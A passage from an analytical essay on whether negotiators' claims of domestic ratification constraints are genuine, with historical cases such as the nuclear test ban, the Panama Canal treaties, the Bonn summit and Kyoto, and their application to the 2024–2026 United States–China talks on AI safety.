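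Their evidence on divided governments does not depend on that assumption. They found ten cases in which a government favoured integration in some area while its parliament's decisive party did not. In five cases, from Austria, Denmark and Finland, the government was only moderately in favour, and the treaty came fairly close to what it wanted. In the other five, from France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, the government was much keener than its parliament, and the treaty was far from what most of these governments wanted, with Sweden the exception. Milner and Rosendorff predicted this pattern, but ten cases are too few to establish it.

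Denmark's positions were closest to the final treaty on both kinds of issue. Its law required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, the Maastricht Treaty, in 1992. The other governments knew about both, so Denmark's claim to be constrained was unusually easy to believe. Its success fits models in which a constraint works because the other side can see it.

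However, a government's position can also be close to the outcome by luck. Schneider and colleagues take this point from the political theorist Brian Barry, who distinguished the power to change a decision from the luck of wanting what others want. If Denmark's views happened to be near the middle, it would have done well without a referendum. To tell whether power or luck explains the result, researchers would need to know what the other governments would have agreed to if Danish law had been different.

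In earlier work on Amsterdam, which König and Slapin build on, König and Simon Hug found that states with constraints in more areas gained more from the treaty. They also found that the negotiators dropped contentious issues so that every country could ratify. Constraints may therefore have helped individual governments while making the treaty less ambitious. In an AI agreement, negotiators might drop inspections or limits on training for the same reason.

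A domestic constraint is probably more useful for resisting a demand than for making one. A hostile legislature helps a country refuse AI limits that others propose. But a country that wants others to accept limits may have to offer something in return, and a hostile legislature makes that offer harder to deliver.

### Why the findings differ

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as constraints. A committee that can advise a minister is much weaker than a legislature that can reject a treaty, and a threat made during the talks may be empty. The results support the conjecture most strongly where the ratifier has a real veto and the other governments know it.

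The number of countries also matters. Schneider and colleagues note that when two parties negotiate, a small difference in constraints can move their model's outcome almost all the way to the more constrained side. When 15 governments negotiate, constraints on one side of an issue often cancel out those on the other. Evidence from European lawmaking may therefore understate what a constraint could achieve in talks between only the United States and China.

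The statistical tests also cover only negotiations that produced a law or a treaty, so they can show whether constrained governments did well in those negotiations but not how often a constraint prevented an agreement. A government considering inventing a constraint has to weigh both effects, and these tests provide only part of the evidence it needs.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens if there is no deal. In Humphreys's model, no deal is the worst outcome for everybody, and ratifiers consistently help their negotiator except when the negotiators are extremely impatient. In Tarar's 2005 model, constraints can help a president but hurt a prime minister. Humphreys attributes the harm to the assumption that legislators receive a payoff if they refuse to ratify. When he removes that payoff, the legislature in the parliamentary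 case has no effect.

### If failure means an AI race

When a trade negotiation fails, existing tariffs usually stay in place and the governments can try again next year. If AI safety negotiations fail, both countries could develop more powerful systems with fewer precautions because each fears falling behind. None of these models or tests was designed for such a situation, but the burden example can include it.

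Suppose a race would leave each country 10 units worse off. A's government would now accept a burden of up to 80 to avoid it, and B's government would let A carry as little as 20, so the total gain from a deal rises from 40 to 60. The effect on the constraint depends on whether A's legislature also believes a race would be harmful.

| A's legislature | Cap | Deal | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
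| No legislature | None | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Had a cap of 45, now fears a race | 55 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Has a cap of 45, does not fear a race | 45 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Has a cap of 25, does not fear a race | 25 | 25 | 55 | 5 |

If A's legislature fears a race, it becomes willing to accept more, and its cap no longer affects the deal. But if it sees no danger, it keeps its old cap, which now brings A more than before because B is more anxious to settle. B here accepts a cap of 25, which would have ended the talks if failure meant an unchanged status quo.

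A's government therefore has a reason to leave its own legislators uninformed, because it can get better terms if B is worried about a race and A's legislature is not. If B's government does the same, the two legislatures may have limits that no deal can satisfy, and each country then loses 30 units instead of 20. The strategy can also fail if A overestimates how much B fears a race. If B expects to lose only 4 units in a race, it will refuse a burden of 25 for A, and the talks will collapse.

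A race also makes a false claim somewhat more profitable. In the earlier calculation about a bare claim, B accepted a cap of 45 only if it thought the cap was at least 62.5 percent likely to be real. Including the losses from a race lowers that threshold to about 58 percent, because B's safe gain from accepting rises from 15 to 25, proportionally more than the rise from 40 to 60 in what it could gain by rejecting a false claim.

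The influence Humphreys describes depends on patience, because a legislature can hold out for a better offer only if it minds delay less than its own negotiator does. If AI companies are advancing quickly, each month without an agreement could make the eventual agreement less valuable, and a legislature that understands this will be less willing to wait. A legislature that pays little attention to AI may be very patient, which would strengthen its negotiator. But its patience would come from underestimating the harm of delay, and the country would still suffer that harm if B did not give way.

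The assumption that failure hurts everybody may also be wrong. A country that leads in AI might expect to win a race. Suppose A's government thinks a race would leave it 15 units better off and B 15 worse off. A would then accept a burden of at most 55, and B would let A carry as little as 15, so the two would settle on 35 even without a legislature. A legislative cap of 45 would not change that result. If A's envoy cited the cap, the claim could be true, but it would not explain why A was asking for so much. Concessions aimed at A's legislators would have no effect on the terms, and B would do better to change what A's government expects from a race.

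## Earlier claims of constraint checked against the record

A negotiator who says a deal would fail at home is predicting the result of a vote that usually never takes place. Later votes, memoirs and archives can still show whether the negotiator had grounds for the prediction and whether domestic opposition was the real obstacle. Enough evidence survives to check such claims for the nuclear test ban talks, the Panama Canal treaties, the Bonn summit and the Kyoto Protocol.

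### The test ban: how many inspections?

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to some suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year, and by late 1962 much of the argument was about how many visits to allow.

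Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both mentioned opposition at home. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, sent privately in December 1962, Kennedy (1963) called inspections essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because no agreement would be reliable without them. *The Improbable Triumvirate*, a memoir by Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two men, reports what Khrushchev told him in April 1963. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections by assuring it that the Americans would then sign. He said that the Americans had instead asked for more, which made him look foolish, and that he would not go back to the Council for a higher number.

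Official documents and histories confirm most of the figures. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections to July 1960. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives 20 as the standard American figure of the early 1960s, which came from a plan to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The later Western figures are in Kennedy's letter and in a joint letter to Khrushchev from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, which is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

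| Date | Western demand, inspections a year | Soviet offer, inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Khrushchev seems to have believed that three inspections would be enough. A Soviet official named Zhukov told Cousins that the chairman was convinced of this, and cited a conversation with Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. When Kennedy refused, Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Khrushchev also thought that Arthur Dean, the American ambassador to the talks, had mentioned a figure between two and four, but Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. If Khrushchev did promise the Council that three would settle the matter, he may have done so in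 good faith, and his mistake about the American limit then made his own limit harder to change.

The Americans were no better at understanding the Soviet position. The National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* transcribes a White House tape on which Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, reports that Khrushchev could not see why the United States would not accept two or three inspections, while the Americans could not see why he would not go up to seven. Robert Kennedy was also struck by the "complete lack of understanding" of the American system in a message from Moscow, which assumed that capitalists seeking war profits were making policy. President Kennedy did take the idea of Soviet domestic pressure seriously. He told Cousins that he and Khrushchev were in much the same position, each with hard-liners at home.

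Kennedy's own constraint was largely genuine. The secretary of state under his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had been willing to accept imperfect inspections, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on ironclad ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, also wanted to keep testing. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition at Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty. As late as 9 July 1963, Kennedy was discussing that opposition with their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, on a tape described by the Acronym Institute (2007).

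Kennedy, however, was privately willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the Soviets agreed on how inspectors would work, so seven was not his real limit. Any such treaty would still have gone to the Senate, so he either thought that five might pass or was ready to fight for it. His officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Senate was hostile, but nobody had established how few inspections would lead it to reject a treaty.

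Khrushchev's claim is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections more than two years before the exchange with Kennedy, so the figure did not originate in a Council debate of 1962. However, the Soviets had withdrawn the offer in late 1961, and Khrushchev may well have needed to persuade his colleagues before restoring it. He chaired the Council, so it seems unlikely to have bound him, but his colleagues in the party leadership were able to remove him in 1964.

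Khrushchev also had his own reasons to refuse inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson expected him to accept one or two inspections a year at most and probably none. Khrushchev would probably have rejected seven inspections whatever the Council thought, so the main obstacle was his own reluctance. The claim about the Council could still be true, but checking it would require Soviet records of what its members said.

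Full honesty about numbers might not have saved the comprehensive ban. Kennedy's private minimum of five inspections a year was still above Khrushchev's three. In April 1963 the Western governments suggested a quota spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, put it at 30 inspections over seven years, or about 4.3 a year, only slightly more than the Soviet offer. Yet by then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even the three. If the dispute had really been about what number the Council would accept, he would have had little reason to back away from agreement as the West moved closer to his offer.

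The three governments got around the dispute by leaving underground tests legal, so there was nothing for inspectors to check. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. The United States had suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea until the late spring of 1963.

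This solution also removed most of the opposition in Washington. The Joint Chiefs supported ratification in a statement of 12 August, listed in the State Department's *August 1963*, after the White House had accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September. Senators were voting on a treaty that let American weapons laboratories keep testing underground, so the large majority does not prove that Kennedy had exaggerated the Senate's hostility. Reaching agreement had meant giving up most of the original aim. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

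### Panama: 67 votes needed, 68 obtained

The claim of constraint in the Panama Canal talks was unusually exact. The secretary of state warned that the treaty needed the votes of 67 senators. President Carter also wrote personally to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate, as Putnam recounts. In September 1977 the two leaders signed two treaties, one to transfer the canal to Panama by the end of 1999 and the other to guarantee its neutrality.

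Torrijos had good reason to believe the warning. In the mid-1970s more than a third of the Senate, enough to block a treaty, had sponsored a resolution against giving up American sovereignty over the canal. He also acted as though he believed the warning. In October 1977, when senators complained that the neutrality treaty was vague about American rights, he joined Carter in a public statement that the United States could defend the canal but could not intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

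The Senate approved the neutrality treaty in March 1978 and the canal treaty in April, each by 68 votes to 32. A change of two votes would have defeated either treaty. That margin is about the strongest evidence a ratification vote can give that a constraint was genuine.

The narrow margin is slightly misleading, because a president who bargains for votes one senator at a time stops when he has enough, and a senator from a state where the treaty is unpopular would rather vote no if it will pass anyway. A few of the 32 opponents might have voted yes if Carter had needed them. The vote therefore shows that the Senate was close to rejecting the treaty, but not that one more concession to Panama would have defeated it.

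The concessions senators won before they voted are better evidence that the Senate's hostility was real. Dennis DeConcini of Arizona obtained a condition that allowed the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. Carter accepted this because he needed the votes, although it caused an outcry in Panama and put the agreement at risk. The Senate then attached a statement to the second treaty denying any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Carter would hardly have endangered a finished agreement to satisfy hostility he had invented to get better terms.

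The episode also departs from the simple model in which ratifiers can only accept or reject a deal. Putnam acknowledges that reservations somewhat break this rule. In Panama's case, the senators changed the terms after the negotiators had signed, and Torrijos had to choose between the altered deal and none. A counterpart who makes a concession to secure ratification may therefore have to make another later.

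### Bonn: a real obstacle and a false reluctance

Before the Bonn summit, Helmut Schmidt said publicly that Germany should not have to stimulate its economy to help less careful countries. This was a pose, though Putnam found that only Schmidt's closest advisers suspected it. Afterwards, people remembered the agreement as one that foreigners had forced on Germany.

Schmidt faced a real domestic constraint on the stimulus, although he feigned his own reluctance. Officials in his office and in the economics ministry had argued privately for the stimulus in early 1978, as had members of his Social Democratic party and the trade unions, partly because an election was due in 1980. But they had little hope of overcoming opponents such as the finance ministry and the central bank.

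Schelling's negotiator points to opponents at home to avoid a concession, but Schmidt wanted the concession and needed foreign pressure to get it past his opponents. His pose let him present the stimulus at home as something an international bargain required, while asking other countries for something in return for a policy he already favoured.

Other participants did much the same. In Japan, the trade ministry and some business interests used American demands as an argument against the finance ministry, which opposed more spending. One finance ministry insider attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press the United States harder over its oil imports. A government that asked for less out of consideration for these domestic difficulties would have disappointed the officials it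 was negotiating with.

Carter's claim at Bonn concerned U.S. oil price controls, which held domestic prices below the world level and encouraged Americans to import and burn more oil. Through Senator Byrd, the majority leader, he told Schmidt that Congress would accept an end to the controls by 1981 but not at once. The Americans had to persuade their partners both that the president's powers were limited and that he could keep his promise. They apparently succeeded, since the agreement did not make any country's action conditional on another acting first.

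The first half of Byrd's message was true. Congress had blocked price decontrol for years, and Carter's proposed tax to bring oil up to the world price failed in the Senate in 1978. The second half was even more certain, because a 1975 law allowed the president to lift the controls without a vote starting in June 1979, and his authority to keep them would expire at the end of September 1981. Decontrol in 1981 therefore required nothing further from Congress, as anyone could have confirmed by reading the statute.

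Carter had promised at Bonn to raise oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980, but the plan he announced in April 1979 reached that level only in October 1981. Putnam attributes the delay to Carter's political advisers, who wanted the cost to voters to come after the 1980 presidential election. Congress had been a real constraint on raising prices immediately, but the White House chose the extra nine months, and an ally who blamed Congress for them would have been wrong.

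### Kyoto: was the Senate the cause?

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution was not binding, but American negotiators could point to it as evidence of what the Senate would refuse.

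Other governments almost certainly knew of the Byrd–Hagel resolution, but they had a good answer to it. At a 1995 conference in Berlin, the United States had agreed that this round of talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. The resolution called on American negotiators to obtain what their government had already conceded, and the developing countries refused to reopen the question.

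The resulting protocol did not meet the Senate's first condition. President Clinton's administration signed it anyway in November 1998, but said it would not seek ratification without meaningful participation by key developing countries, and never submitted it to the Senate. Congress also barred federal agencies from spending money to implement the protocol before ratification.

The vote of 95 to 0 somewhat exaggerates the opposition. Some senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry of Massachusetts, voted for the resolution as an instruction to the negotiators. But the Senate was still a genuine constraint in 1998, because the protocol had no realistic chance of approval. Even if all five senators who did not vote had supported it, Clinton would have needed 62 of the other 95 to approve a text that did not meet the conditions they had set.

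Signing the Kyoto Protocol and then waiting to submit it to the Senate was also convenient for Clinton, because his administration kept the credit abroad for joining and avoided a humiliating defeat at home. In the Kennedy Round, a case of involuntary defection, the negotiators had expected Congress to agree, whereas the Senate had announced its view before the final bargaining at Kyoto began. One explanation for signing anyway is Battaglini and Harstad's, which points to Vice President Gore's electoral motives. Another is that the administration hoped developing countries would later make commitments that it could take to the Senate.

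The Senate mattered much less after January 2001. In March, President George W. Bush told a group of senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote in support. By then, his opposition was enough to prevent ratification, even if 67 senators had favored it.

One way to tell whether the Senate caused each president's decision or was a convenient justification for it is to suppose that its consent was guaranteed. Clinton would then probably have ratified the protocol, and Bush would not. Senate opposition, recorded in the same vote, was the main obstacle for Clinton but a supporting argument for Bush.

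Other countries bore the consequences of the misjudgement. They had accepted international emissions trading largely because the United States insisted on it, and trading remained in the protocol after the United States left. The Senate's hostility may have strengthened the American negotiators' position on trading, but it could not win commitments from developing countries.

### How often are such claims true?

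None of these four cases contains a constraint that was clearly invented from nothing, but four cases are too few to show that such inventions are rare. If a third of all claimed constraints were invented, four cases picked at random would still include no invented ones about 20 percent of the time, since (2/3)⁴ is roughly 0.2.

These four cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because the domestic fight was fierce or the bargain was unusual, and both make a genuine constraint more likely. Successful bluffs seldom come to light, so few are likely to become famous. The sample leaves out talks that governments never started because each believed the other's excuses.

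All four cases also involve the United States, which has an unusually demanding two-thirds rule for treaties and unusually open archives. Kennedy's private willingness to accept five inspections is on record, but the discussions in Khrushchev's Council are not available. It is therefore easier to catch an American president exaggerating than a Soviet leader. That matters for any lesson about China, whose internal deliberations are at least as hard to observe.

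Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but participants have reputations to protect. Jacobson and Stein spoke to Eisenhower, Dean and all three presidential science advisers involved in the test ban talks, among many others. They gave no citations for what they learned, so readers cannot tell which official supplied a particular account. Robert Strauss, the American trade negotiator, wrote that he spent as much time bargaining with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. This supports the view that winning domestic approval takes real work, although a negotiator who wanted credit for that work would say the same thing.

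Johansson's *Negotiations as Usual* (University of Gothenburg, 2015) examines more systematically how government negotiators talk about domestic constraints. It combines interviews with a survey of the officials who represent their governments in the preparatory bodies of the EU's Council, where they discuss proposals before ministers decide. Earlier tests of the Schelling conjecture had mostly inferred domestic constraints from the strength of parliaments or the views of parties.

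Johansson distinguishes three ways of using such a statement. In distributive bargaining, a negotiator cites the parliament at home to get a larger share. In integrative bargaining, the same information helps the governments find a package they can all accept. In rhetorical action, the negotiator appeals to a shared norm, for example that partners in a union of democracies should respect one another's parliaments. A British or Danish official who said "our parliament will never accept this" could be using the statement in any of these ways.

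The survey asks how likely officials are to cite domestic constraints. Johansson then compares each country's share of these statements in a preparatory body with its share of influence there, and examines whether the relationship depends on the country's size or its parliament's power. Johansson finds that citing domestic constraints is an everyday practice, and reports no effect on influence for small member states.

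If negotiators routinely claim domestic constraints, their counterparts can learn little from such a claim, but they would also be wrong to treat it as a sign of bad faith.

Small countries' statements may have no effect because their partners discount them, or because their partners believe them but go ahead anyway, since other Council members can often outvote a small state. A link between statements and influence in a large country would also be ambiguous, because influential governments may talk more about everything.

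This design compares what officials say with how much influence they have, not with what their parliaments would have accepted, so it does not measure honesty either. To find out how often claimed constraints are true, researchers would have to record the claims during the talks, including talks that failed, and then compare each one with confidential evidence about the ratifiers. Governments have little incentive to help with such a study, because officials who feign a constraint depend on nobody being able to check it.

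## Domestic constraints in the United States–China talks on AI

The talks between the United States and China on AI are recent, so outsiders can record claims of domestic constraint as officials make them, although the archives needed to check those claims may stay closed for decades. American officials have publicly refused several proposals, usually giving a reason, but none of these officials appears to have cited Congress.

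### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, along with officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry.

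American officials said beforehand that their restrictions on technology sales were not negotiable, and the Chinese delegation used the meeting to object to them. The talks produced no agreement, which an opinion article in Townhall (2026) attributes to a lack of leverage. The executive branch had set these restrictions itself. The Commerce Department imposed the main controls on advanced chips by regulation in October 2022 and could have relaxed them without a vote in Congress.

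In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, because the Biden administration had already adopted this rule for American forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Biden could therefore agree to it with two months left in office and without seeking approval at home. An agreement that only confirms what a government is already doing reveals little about the country's win-set.

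### Beijing, New York and Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed 'Standard' AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* reported the remark and objected that no such standard exists. The two sides agreed to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Outsiders could not tell from those summaries what either side had asked for or refused.

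On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, describes the meeting as a consultation on economic and trade issues at which the teams also discussed AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, however.

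Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On the morning of their meeting, 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI, would be a big topic. But he said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

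The summit did produce two modest agreements. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

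The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one describes the same dialogue and channel but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". The name has no practical effect, but the difference is a reason to be careful with Trump's remark that China also wanted to leave AI alone, since Xi did not confirm it in public and struck a more cooperative tone the same day.

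### Shenzhen and the dialogue planned for November

Before the next summit, Bessent gave a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is a much smaller commitment than requiring tests, because each country can share what its own experts know without requiring developers to do anything.

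Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Ratifiers cannot approve or reject an undefined minimum, so this agreement does not test anyone's win-set either.

The clearest result was the leaders' agreement, reported by Bessent the next day, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Both versions go further than the Lima statement, which covered only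 nuclear weapons.

The agreement is an oral understanding, so it needs no approval in Washington. A binding version might fall under the federal law on agreements that limit the armed forces, and an American negotiator who cited Congress as a constraint could then point to that law.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since the September summit. The White House had promised an exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government one "in November 2026", but no report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. Neither government has blamed domestic opposition for any delay. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is due in Miami in mid-December.

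### The reasons officials gave for refusing

Trump made most of the recorded refusals. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports the first, which he made in Ireland in answer to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had called on the industry to slow down the day before. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports that he returned to the subject the next day, for the third time in three days. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a limit that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set after the September summit.

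| Date in 2026 | Speaker and setting | What he rejected | Reason he gave | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Trump, to reporters in Ireland | Slowing down or regulating AI | The United States leads China, and "whoever wins AI wins" | *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* |
| 14 September | Trump, in public remarks | New guardrails | A strong, smart president is the only guardrail needed | Scribner |
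| 22 September | Trump, at the UN General Assembly | International control of AI | It would be a "globalist scheme" | Roytburg |
| 24 September | Trump, in a post before meeting Xi | New guardrails at the summit | The Justice Department is already a guardrail, and China agrees | Roytburg |
| Around the September summit | Trump | New guardrails | He wanted to preserve American leadership | The Straits Times |
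| After the September summit | Kratsios, in a post on X | Global governance of AI | The United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" | Stan |
| 19 November | Trump, in Shenzhen | Strong regulation | It would control and suppress the technology | BigGo Finance |

These statements all concern what the president or his administration wants. Nobody in the table says that the Senate would reject an agreement, that American companies would refuse to comply or that hawkish officials would block it. Trump has expressed personal reluctance but has not claimed a domestic constraint.

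This finding covers only public statements. Bessent may have described the mood in Congress to He Lifeng in private, as Carter did to Schmidt through Senator Byrd. American officials have also had little reason to mention Congress in the talks, because a president can agree to a dialogue, an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods without it. Chinese officials could easily have dismissed a claim that the Senate would refuse them. Such a claim will become more useful to a negotiator if the talks reach mandatory testing or limits on training, which would need legislation.

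By the test applied earlier to the Kyoto Protocol, Trump's stated reason for refusing an AI agreement fairly clearly does not depend on Congress. He would still want to stay ahead of China even if Congress's consent were guaranteed. George W. Bush's position on Kyoto was similar, except that he also cited the Senate's vote.

Trump's reason also matches the version of the burden example in which A expects to win a race. If he means it, China would do best to persuade him that the American lead is smaller than he thinks, or that a serious accident would also hurt the country in the lead.

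But his refusals were not final. On 24 September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and eight weeks later he favoured minimum guardrails. Congress held no vote in between that would have freed him to change his position. Midterm elections took place in that period, but the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not connect his change of tone with them.

Trump publicly rejected guardrails in the same week that Bessent proposed the alert channel. Roytburg takes this as an early sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy do not fully match. But the two positions are compatible, because an alert channel puts no limits on developers. Trump may also have been feigning opposition, as Schmidt did before the Bonn summit. No evidence of this has appeared, so the simpler reading is that he opposes rules for American companies and accepts an alert channel.

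### What Congress would accept

The most direct evidence of support in Congress is a letter that 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, sent the day before the Washington summit. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical means to check compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They took the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as their example. A group of House Democrats had sent a milder letter on 18 September calling for sustained dialogue on AI risks.

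These senators want more than the administration has been willing to negotiate. If Trump's envoys told China that Congress would not tolerate even a discussion of testing rules, China could cite the letter in reply. The letter is much weaker evidence that an agreement would pass. Most Senate Democrats did not sign it, and no Republican did. Signing also committed the senators to very little, because they were asking the president to consider a pause, not voting for one that might slow down companies in their own states.

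Congress has been more hostile to selling China advanced chips. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment around the time his colleagues were asking for a safety agreement. Both parties raised concerns about sales by the chipmaker Nvidia before the Beijing summit, according to Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026). A year earlier, the Office of Senator Cortez Masto's *Letter to POTUS re PRC Trade Negotiations* (2025) warned Trump that a trade deal that sacrificed national security would be neither fair nor great.

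The difference between these two subjects matters because, as Roytburg reports, looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. Suppose China offers to accept testing rules if the United States sells it better chips. Senators who would approve the testing rules alone might reject the package. An American negotiator could then truthfully cite Congress as an obstacle, but the senators would be objecting to the chip sales, not the testing rules. China could respond by asking for something else, such as lower tariffs.

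Even on chips, Congress has so far pressured the president more than it has blocked him. In December 2025 Trump told Xi that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent cut, according to Mediaite's *Trump Announces That China Will Pay the U.S. ‘$25%’*. He did this despite opposition from members of both parties. Congress could still take the decision away from him by writing chip limits into law, but until it does, a claim that Congress prevents chip sales is at best a prediction.

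The administration itself tightened the chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The timing would suit a government that wanted a limit in place before the meeting, and a rule announced in public is harder to trade away quietly. But a security controversy at Nvidia had put the administration under pressure to act, and Bessent presented the controls as a matter of proper security. Nobody in the administration has described them as a bargaining device. Even if they were meant for bargaining, they would be a weak chosen constraint, because the Commerce Department issued them and can withdraw them.

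American voters are worried about AI, which makes it harder to argue that the public would punish a president for agreeing to safety rules. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 83 percent of respondents were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI. It also reports overwhelming support for more government action to secure the most advanced systems. The institute is aligned with Trump and supports Bessent leading talks with China, which is some evidence that Trump could sign a modest agreement without losing his supporters.

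This concern does not show whether voters would accept limits on the United States if China accepted them too. A voter who fears that China will misuse AI might support an agreement that restrains both countries, or might want the United States to race ahead. Voters worried about AI may also care more about jobs or electricity bills than about a treaty. The poll is evidence against a claim that the public rejects AI safety rules in general, but it does not show how voters would react to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

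Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The party whose members asked for an agreement will then decide which bills reach a vote. This should help an agreement that Congress approves by ordinary legislation, but a treaty would still need many Republican votes to reach 67 in the Senate.

The election also changes which excuses are plausible. A Republican president could tell China that a Democratic Congress would reject anything he signed, either out of partisanship or because it considered the terms too generous. The claim about generous terms would be believable for chips but would sound odd for safety rules, since the best-known congressional demands have been for a stronger agreement than Trump has offered. A Democratic Congress might reject a weak agreement in the hope of a better one, as the patient legislature does in Humphreys's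 model. The United States would then be asking China for stricter safety rules, and Trump could cite Congress's opposition to get them only if he wanted them too.

### Who could refuse in China

No Chinese official appears to have cited domestic opposition in the AI talks either. When China has explained refusals in related talks, it has blamed American conduct. In July 2024 the foreign ministry said it was suspending talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, saying the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

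Putnam thought that an entrenched dictatorship could not convincingly claim to be constrained by domestic pressure. If He Lifeng told Bessent that China's security services would never accept foreign inspectors, Bessent could reply that Xi appoints the heads of those services.

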